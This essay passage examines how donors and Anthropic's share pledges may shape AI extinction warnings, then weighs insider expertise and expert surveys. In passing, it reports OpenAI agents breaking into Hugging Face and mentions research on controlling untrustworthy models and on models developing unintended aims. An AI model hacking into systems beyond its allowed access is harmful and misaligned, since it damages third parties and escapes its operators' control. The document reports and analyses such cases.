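People who leave an AI company to warn about it still need somebody to pay them. Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit. Like most organisations that study or campaign about the risk of human extinction, it depends on donations. These organisations have few large donors, several of whom own or used to own shares in AI companies.

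Money could shape what the public hears in three ways. A donor can pay people to say things they would not otherwise say. A donor can support people who already hold an opinion, so that they get the jobs and the publicity. And people can keep quiet for fear of losing money. Only the first requires the speaker to be insincere, so showing that advocates mean what they say does not rule out the other two.

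### The donors and their shares

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away $7 billion and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Much of this goes to global health and farm animals, but the AI grants are large for a small field. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists its total assets in 2024 as $7.94 billion.

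Moskovitz's money has gone to two of the companies that his grantees assess. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. Moskovitz later became one of Anthropic's first investors. According to a New York Times article reproduced in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), he and Tuna moved that stake, now worth billions, into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell whether groups that assess Anthropic will receive any of the proceeds. Some of Coefficient's other gains will help pay for mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria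 Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who compared safety research to defusing a bomb, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He also helped start the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre that Huw Price once directed, and he gives to many smaller AI safety groups. In 2023 he signed the institute's letter asking for a six-month pause, which would have applied to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

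Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015. The largest gift it has received came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who donated memecoins that turned out to be worth about $665 million. With that much in reserve, the institute can risk offending almost anyone, including Musk, and it has given his company xAI a failing grade.

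For most of 2022 the field had another rich patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His Future Fund opened in February and had committed about $160 million by September. FTX and its sister firm also invested $500 million in Anthropic. In November the exchange collapsed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Groups that had counted on his grants never received them, and some had to return earlier payments. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million. The bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to compensate creditors.

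FTX's collapse offers a rough test of whether its money was creating the alarm. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX, and six months after that funding ended, it published the best-known warning of extinction yet. The test is weak because Open Philanthropy also supported the Center and replaced some of the money other groups lost, but there is no sign that the groups stopped worrying after the collapse.

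### Anthropic's promised billions

Anthropic and its staff have promised much more than Moskovitz or Bankman-Fried gave. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares. The company has also put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. About half the staff have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches those pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones.

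The values below use the closing share price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026, as reported by Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The employee figure is an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, adjusted to the same price.

| | Value at $87.64 a share | Change in value if the share price moves by $10 | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | $13.5 billion | Each founder |
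| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $8.5 billion | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | $8 billion | Mostly the employees |

Between the close of the first day's trading and 23 November, the share price fell by $9.53. The three pools together lost about $29 billion, roughly four times what Coefficient has given away since it began.

The founders' pledges are the least certain part. Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. They could also give the shares away without losing control. Sataua reports that the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and that each can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to use the special share. However, a separate trust can appoint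 most of the board.

The pledge reduces a founder's personal stake but does not remove the conflict of interest. An average founder's holding was worth about $21 billion in late November, so a founder who keeps a fifth would still have about $4 billion. The causes the founder cares about also now depend on the value of the rest. A founder who expects to save lives with the money might feel more obliged to keep that value high than one who planned to spend it on themselves.

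The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that its board may give the fund another 2% of Anthropic for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, and that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving. Its example of what the fund might do is help workers who lose out to AI. The announcement doesn't say that the fund will pay for outside scrutiny of Anthropic, so the fund's size alone doesn't show that those who scrutinize the company will depend on its money.

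Most of this money has not yet been paid out. In February 2026 current and former employees got their first chance to sell shares, up to a total of $6 billion, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November. The pledges therefore cannot have paid for the warnings of the past decade, though groups may already be acting with the money in mind.

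OpenAI has a comparable arrangement. Its foundation owns 26% of the business, a stake worth roughly $130 billion on paper, and has begun making grants. In *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition that monitors the company, asks whether the foundation is real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

### What depends on the share price

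Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He took an outside estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets and assumed that donors would spend a tenth of it each year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes from this that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

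That is true of the total, but the share price is probably not what would keep any one group quiet. A group might spend $10 million a year and get $6 million of it from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. If it published a damning report and the shares fell 5%, its donors would be 5% poorer and might cut their gifts by $300,000. If the report offended them and they stopped giving, the group would lose all $6 million. Offending donors is the greater danger, and it would be just as great if they had sold their shares years ago.

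Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but that doesn't exclude reviewers who hope for donations from its employees. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, has acknowledged that these employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kind of non-profit that might do the reviewing, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares but hopes for $5 million from people who do has a conflict of interest by Dennis Thompson's definition. By his tests the conflict is serious, because the gain is large compared with the group's normal income.

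The groups handle potential conflicts of interest very differently. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks what AI can do, accepts money from the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Coefficient Giving's policy requires staff who investigate or recommend a grant to disclose close relationships that might create a conflict.

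Readers who want a well-informed account of this money will often have to get it from someone who has received some of it. Transformer's article, for example, discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder and that two other people or groups mentioned in the article have given money to Transformer's publisher.

### Has anyone bought a warning?

It is very hard to find evidence that a donor has paid anyone to give a warning of extinction they didn't believe. Most of the leading advocates published their fears before the big grants began, and many turned down better-paid work in the industry.

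The clearest case of a company seeking out useful opinions concerns regulation of Google rather than existential risk. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had spent years financing academic papers that supported its side in regulatory disputes, paying professors between $5,000 and $400,000. Some did not disclose the money, and some let Google suggest changes before publication. Even in this case, professors said they had only written what they already thought. If so, Google was paying scholars who already agreed with it to write more, rather than changing their views.

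Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had a more direct financial interest in what he was saying. The Center's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047. While legislators were considering the bill in the summer of 2024, Hendrycks was also a co-founder of Gray Swan, a new company that sells AI safety and security tools. Critics pointed out that the bill's audit requirement could bring Gray Swan customers. That July, he announced that he would give up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

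The critics had found a real conflict of interest, and Hendrycks should have told the legislators about it before they did. But it explains little about his opinions. He had organised the one-sentence warning of extinction more than a year earlier, before Gray Swan existed, and he kept supporting the bill after he no longer stood to gain. Outsiders don't know what his shares were worth, so it is difficult to judge how strongly giving them up showed his sincerity.

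### Who gets hired and heard

The evidence for selection is much better, partly because donors openly say they fund people whose work they think matters. Suppose 30 of the 100 researchers in a field are worried about some danger. A donor pays for 60 new posts, and 54 of them go to worried people because those are the people who apply. Now 84 of 160 researchers are worried, and a survey would show concern rising from 30% to 53% even though nobody had changed their mind or lied.

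Joe Carlsmith, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025, describes how the donor formed its views. From 2019 he worked on a team there investigating whether to expect "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", as its members put it. Carlsmith says these were hypotheses, and that the team published its reasoning so that a thoughtful reader who did not trust its staff could still find mistakes. Its reports became some of the most widely read work in the field. A research agenda that begins with a funder's hypotheses is likely to attract people who find them plausible.

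Open Philanthropy also paid for disagreement. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI and divided $225,000 among six winners, most of whom argued that the danger was smaller or further away than it thought. One winning essay was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. A funder that wanted only alarm would not have awarded these prizes. But a prize from one summer's contest probably has less influence than a salary paid for years, and Coefficient has since conceded, in a post that Transformer quotes, that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and needs other donors to "correct our blind spots".

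Those other donors may have the same blind spots. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. The people who build the models, those who check them and those who pay the checkers often know one another and share a worldview. This network can extend into government too. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through a fellowship programme, for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Berger presents such funding as a benefit, since philanthropy trains experts whom regulators can later hire.

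When donors choose whom to fund, they also decide which advocates the public doesn't hear. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a protest group that wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may just think that protests don't work, and a rejected applicant is not the best judge of a funder's reasons. But Karnofsky has argued for helping companies to do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", and donors who agree will naturally pass over a group whose purpose is to slow them down. This may favour Anthropic even if nobody intends it.

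Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of current AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most sweeping version of this charge. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, aim for a technological utopia and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say rich believers fund both the race to build general AI and the warnings about it. In their view, the people building it and the people warning about it both treat general AI as the most important thing in the world, which leaves the public without safe, narrow tools and with little attention given to present harms.

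James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of the argument in 2023, calling it a conspiracy theory that ignored the movements' left-wing members and their quarrels with one another. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), Ozy Brennan similarly complained that the label lumps together people who disagree about most things. Brennan's reply also had a funder, since it appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that came out of effective altruism.

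Using the argument about eugenics to decide whether AI is dangerous would be a genetic fallacy, because an idea's origins don't make it false. The argument about money is stronger because the record supports it. Musk, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried all funded both frontier AI companies and people who warn about them. This shows that a few donors had unusual influence over which questions got asked. It can't show that the answers were wrong, and many of the conference authors who told Grace and colleagues that they feared extinction didn't need these donors' money.

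### Keeping quiet

Silence is the hardest effect of funding to document, because the evidence is what people did not say. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave a rare first-hand account. In 2021 they worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk and took money from effective altruist donors. Their paper *Democratising Risk* argued that the field relied on a narrow set of utopian and utilitarian assumptions that most people do not share, and that it should let many more people help decide which risks to run.

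When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that some readers in the movement had criticised the draft helpfully, but that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over it. She did not name the scholars or report that any funder had made a threat, though people who depend on one funder can censor one another without the funder doing anything. Some of those who opposed publication may have done so because they thought the paper was poor, as several commenters openly said it was. The paper did appear, and Kemp went on working at Cambridge. Even so, the account is believable on the central point, because two junior researchers had little to gain by telling it.

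In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and had promised verbally not to train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians.

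The secrecy damaged trust in the result, but there is no clear sign that OpenAI's money bought a good score. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10%, well below the figure reported by OpenAI, its customer. OpenAI may have scored higher because it tested a different version of the model and used more computing power.

The newest allegation comes from Hendrycks, who has said that some groups were afraid of losing funding if they signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared in November 2026 that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. This is one person's claim, and he named no groups. His organisation published and signed the statement, so he also has a motive to attribute missing signatures to fear rather than disagreement. The timing makes the claim plausible, because tens of billions of dollars in charitable pledges were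 about to be fulfilled. A group that expected a share would have had an obvious reason to wait, and would have had nothing to gain by admitting it.

### Groups that bit the hand

Several groups funded by donors with a stake in Anthropic have attacked the company, which they would not do if those donors controlled them. *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists Nate Soares of MIRI as a signatory. MIRI has taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn has been a donor for many years. Another signatory is Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found. The Center for AI Safety received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote the detailed criticism of Anthropic's leaked draft bill, although Coefficient pays most of the publication's costs.

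METR, which takes no company money, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models in October 2026. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. It said the report was "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Mowshowitz covered these doubts about the method in a separate section of his account of the company's troubles that month.

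Moskovitz has criticised the company as well. "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," he told the New York Times on the day its shares began trading. A grantee who attacks Anthropic may therefore be pleasing its largest donor rather than defying him. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". OpenAI seems to have believed something similar. After its agents broke into the software site Hugging Face in July, it brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient finances, to analyse how they had done it. OpenAI would hardly have shown Redwood such embarrassing material if it thought Redwood worked for its main rival.

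These examples show that the money doesn't control everybody, but they are weaker evidence about the groups that stayed silent. The Future of Life Institute has its own reserves, and according to Transformer, MIRI and PauseAI were unlikely to get much from Anthropic's shareholders anyway. The groups with the most to lose do the kind of work Anthropic likes, such as model testing and alignment research, and they are also the best placed to know whether the company is careful.

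### Who pays the critics?

People who dismiss the danger have funders too, and the technology industry is among the biggest. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies at some point, as had more than half of those who had written about the ethics of AI. The Abdallas compared this with the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research for decades in order to look responsible and find friendly experts.

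The study measured who had received money, but not whether it changed what they published, and the tobacco comparison rests on similar methods rather than similar proof of harm. A professor with a Google grant might play down the risk of extinction to protect the industry from regulation, or play it up if Seymour and Serazio are right that doom sells. The figures do show that an academic post doesn't guarantee independence from the companies.

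Many critics of existential risk research avoid corporate money and depend on foundations. After losing her job at Google in a dispute over a paper, Gebru started an institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that serves the public, much of it on jobs, education and democracy. Groups that study present harms have an interest in persuading such donors that extinction is a distraction, and groups that study extinction have the opposite interest. They compete less than this suggests, because Ford and Coefficient prefer different kinds of work and seldom choose between the same applicants.

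Writers on both sides earn money from paid newsletter subscriptions, including the sceptics Gary Marcus and Paris Marx and, on the other side, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. A writer with 2,000 subscribers at $80 a year takes in $160,000 before fees. No single subscriber can threaten that income as a large donor could. But readers subscribed because they liked the writer's opinions, and a sceptic who announced that the danger was real might lose many of them at once. Firm claims also help sell books. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both came out in 2025, and neither would have sold better with a more tentative title.

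The sums are tiny compared with Anthropic's pledges. The gap matters for who can hire the most researchers, but less for judging one person's bias, because $160,000 may be a writer's whole income.

### What OpenAI's subpoenas found

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to investigate whether its critics had hidden funding. Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and it suspected that he was behind some of its other opponents. NBC News reported that October that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised the plan, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog.

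Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, so it was fair to ask whether he had paid for it, and a court would want to know. But the demands went much further. The one to Encode, which a sheriff's deputy brought to Nathan Calvin's home, also asked for private messages about SB 53, a California safety law that had nothing to do with Musk. The Midas Project had to say whom it had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and politicians. A large company can easily pay for this kind of litigation, while a group with a handful of staff may have to stop work to answer. Even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the demands did not look great.

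Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, and Tyler Johnston said the same of the Midas Project. Reporting at the time revealed no secret payment, and Musk's gifts to the Future of Life Institute had been public since 2015. OpenAI had in effect used up much of its critics' time and goodwill and obtained nothing new except the two denials.

One of the seven, the San Francisco Foundation, did later take money from a rival of OpenAI. In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to a fund at the foundation, and Canelakes reports that the first grants went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a church-based charity and a firefighters' toy programme. The gift came too late to explain what the foundation said about OpenAI in 2025, but it would be relevant to anything the foundation says about either company now.

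## Who knows the engineering, and what does that knowledge settle?

Advocates and critics also accuse each other of not understanding the technology, and each accusation is supported by at least one good example. Critics point out that some of the best-known warnings came from people who had never built an AI system, such as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and did not attend high school. Advocates answer that critics keep dismissing abilities that the newest systems already have.

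### The charge against the advocates

Rodney Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In 2017 he told TechCrunch that people who call AI an existential threat, such as Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees, tend not to work in AI and so do not know how hard it is to turn an idea into a working product.

His essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, from the same year, lists the mistakes he thinks such people make. They see a machine perform one task and assume it has the wider competence of a person who can do the same. Someone who can caption a photo of people playing frisbee also knows whether a frisbee is edible, but the captioning software of the time did not. They imagine future machines with no limits, which makes their claims impossible to refute. They also picture a superintelligence arriving in a world otherwise like the present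 one, although people would have met many weaker versions first and adapted to them.

Brooks thought it silly to imagine a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its assigned goal, yet unable to see that it was causing people trouble. Such a program resembles the machine in Yudkowsky's 2013 example, which covers the world with smiling faces. The example assumes that programmers write down a goal and the machine pursues it literally.

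Engineers build the leading models by training a network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict text, then adjusting the numbers further by rewarding answers and actions that people or automatic checks prefer. No line of code contains the model's goal, and the model usually interprets vague requests correctly. Amodei had objected that a machine able to please people would need a detailed understanding of what pleases them, and he was right about that.

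The usual defence, given in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is that an AI might understand that its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. Training also rewards behaviour that looks good to whoever gives the reward, and nobody can yet predict from a model's parameters what it will do in new circumstances. The danger could therefore be real even though the early example got the design wrong. But advocates can no longer argue for it by assuming that an AI will take its instructions literally, and have to show that trained models develop dangerous aims. Critics may also be wary of a conclusion that advocates keep after losing an argument for it, as some people were when CERN kept replacing its reasons for calling the collider safe.

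### The charge against the critics

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wants people to focus on the harm AI does now instead of extinction. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

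In an appendix, Bender and Koller reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably complete the sentence "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model would be able to. OpenAI published its results for GPT-3 that May, before Bender and Koller presented their paper. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right, but only about 9% of the five-digit ones. Models have since moved on to much harder mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) recounts how OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

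Bender and Koller could reply that their main subject was meaning, and that a correct sum does not show that a model knows what numbers mean. They may be right, but this is little reassurance about safety, because a model that breaks into a power grid does the same damage whether or not it understands the word "grid". Their mistake was to infer what models would be able to do from a claim about meaning.

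Many critics make no claim about what the newest AI models can do. Someone who studies biased hiring software doesn't need to know which theorems the newest model can prove. But if that person also argues that work on extinction risk deserves no funding because language models can only imitate, they need to keep up with what the models can do, because the argument depends on it.

### Doing the work and discussing it

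Whether someone has built an AI system is too crude a test of their competence to talk about AI. In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed a finer distinction between contributory and interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, and someone gains it through long conversation with them, not just by reading their papers.

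Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and one of those physicists each answered seven questions about the subject, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven of the researchers could not tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. He could evidently follow an argument about a detector without being able to build one.

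A philosopher or a self-taught writer can therefore become a competent judge of AI by arguing for long enough with people who build it. Yudkowsky did some of this. His institute, MIRI, worked for years on mathematical theories of idealised reasoners, so its staff had contributory expertise in that subject, but its relevance to today's models is disputed.

Contributory expertise can be very narrow. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knows how a model acquires its abilities, but this does not make him an expert on how an army or a parliament would respond to a dangerous model.

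The mathematician Timothy Gowers is beginning to acquire interactional expertise. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in summer 2026, immediately gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers accepted, although he is not an expert and had always worried more about climate change. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is sound, but whether mathematicians can achieve that reduction is a question about AI, on which Gowers's own Fields Medal gives him no authority.

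### Which premises need which knowledge

Arguments about extinction use at least three kinds of knowledge: how AI systems are built, how fast they will improve, and how institutions and adversaries behave. Few people have more than one kind. The table divides the usual argument that AI poses an extinction risk into four premises.

| Premise | Knowledge that bears on it most | People likely to have it |
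|---|---|---|
| AI becomes much more capable than people, including at building AI | How fast systems will improve | Those who measure AI's progress or forecast it |
| Some of these systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and the makers don't correct this in time | How systems are built | Those who train and test models |
| The systems gain enough access to do irreversible harm | How adversaries behave and how well institutions defend themselves | Specialists in computer security, weapons and disease |
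| Companies and governments fail to stop them | How institutions behave | Regulators, historians, political scientists |

If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, the probability of extinction by this route is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Suppose an engineer somehow knew that p₂, the premise about unintended aims, was exactly 40%. If each of the other three could be anything from 20% to 80%, the product of all four could range from 0.3% to 20%. Perfect knowledge of the engineering would rule out near-certain doom on this route, but the worry could still be modest or grave. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also divides the probability into four parts, but offers only rough guesses for them, loosely fitted to what well-known experts have said.

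Expertise does not settle even the premise about improvement. Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, points out that existing systems improve only parts of themselves, within a framework that people designed. AlphaZero taught itself chess but did not redesign how it learns, and AlphaEvolve refines algorithms, including some that help train the model it runs on. He compares this with biology, where seventy years of work have produced many of a cell's components from ordinary chemicals but never a living cell. He also asks what step-by-step optimisation could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

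This is a good objection to anyone who treats today's self-improvement as proof that an unstoppable kind is coming. But the premise doesn't require a machine that improves itself without human help. If AI made human researchers five times as fast, it could improve faster than people can check its safety, even if the researchers still supplied the best ideas.

Tsimerman, also a mathematician, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible, along with predictions that AI will soon kill everyone. A month after Klainerman wrote, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof supports Tsimerman's view of the speed of progress, but it doesn't directly resolve Klainerman's doubt. He had already granted that AI might prove great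 conjectures, and doubted only that it could invent the concepts behind new theories.

People may also worry differently about risks they know and risks they don't. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of a risk only if they had expertise in it. All of them could then choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns, but only twentieth for severity when rated by people with expertise in it. Perhaps it seems worse to people who know less about it, or perhaps the severity scale missed something. The experts also hardly agreed on what to worry about. Only 27% chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if the choices were random.

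### Does working in the industry make a person less reliable?

In September 2026, the public heard about the risk of extinction mainly from people who build AI, and many commentators assumed that these people know best. Ball (2026) took the opposite view in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, whose subheading states that working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more".

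Ball accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere, but objects that neither offered anything an outsider could not have supplied. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the software site Hugging Face. Ball says he could have made up that story himself. He also thinks Hubinger's figure of more than 10% had no basis, and complains that nobody asked how Hubinger reached it.

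Ball adds that Geoffrey Hinton's remarks about machine consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could end all disease in about a decade similarly dismays drug developers. He also objects that people in the industry describe AI agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus, which draws attention away from the companies responsible. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that in the Hugging Face incident the usual safeguards against hacking were off and engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She thinks the model was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off if they had been watching.

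Mitchell's account makes the machine less frightening but the company more frightening, because an operator could have intervened and was not paying attention. This is an example of the fourth premise, that institutions fail to stop a dangerous system in time.

Advocates reply to Ball that insiders see systems the public has not seen. This is sometimes a large advantage. Anthropic had its Mythos models for about four months before it made them generally available, so during that time its staff knew things about AI's ability to break into computers that almost nobody else did. An insider who reported what an unreleased model had done in a test would give evidence that no outsider could match.

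But Coxon and Hubinger mostly gave inside evidence of what people at the companies believe. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. This helps to answer the charge that their warnings are a marketing stunt, but adds little on whether their beliefs are correct. Insiders may also see a model a few months early, but that helps them predict the next year much more than the next decade.

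Ball's examples show that insiders can be as ignorant as anybody else about consciousness, medicine or the probability of extinction, which is a weaker conclusion than the subheading's. To show that the industry makes people less reliable, he would need to compare insiders with similarly knowledgeable outsiders. Such an effect is possible, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for jobs building it, and might then overestimate both its promise and its danger.

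### What AI researchers say about extinction

Surveys reach many more researchers than appear on television. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has polled authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. Alexander reports that more than half of the 1,580 respondents to its 2024 survey, published in 2026, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

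The survey's leader, Katja Grace, defends its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mainly using the nearly identical 2023 edition. Her team wrote to about 20,000 authors and 2,778 replied, which she gives as a 15% response rate. She considers this normal for such a large survey of specialists, but it leaves a lot of room for bias. In the published version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that, depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something as bad. If none of the people who didn't reply would have given so high a chance, the 38% would fall to about 5% of everyone invited.

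A bias that extreme is very unlikely. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, the team paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or no thought put the risk at a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. However, eminent researchers may be under-represented. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited.

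A meeting at Harvard University suggests how much an unrepresentative sample can skew estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend the discussion put the risk at 50.5% on average before it began. The researchers' average in 2023 was 16.2%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and was asked more than two years later.

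The wording of the question causes more trouble than the response rate. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions.

| What the respondent had to estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |

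Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The respondents who saw the word "control" probably found a disaster easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included the broader objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity.

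The format of the answer may matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment on the risk of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

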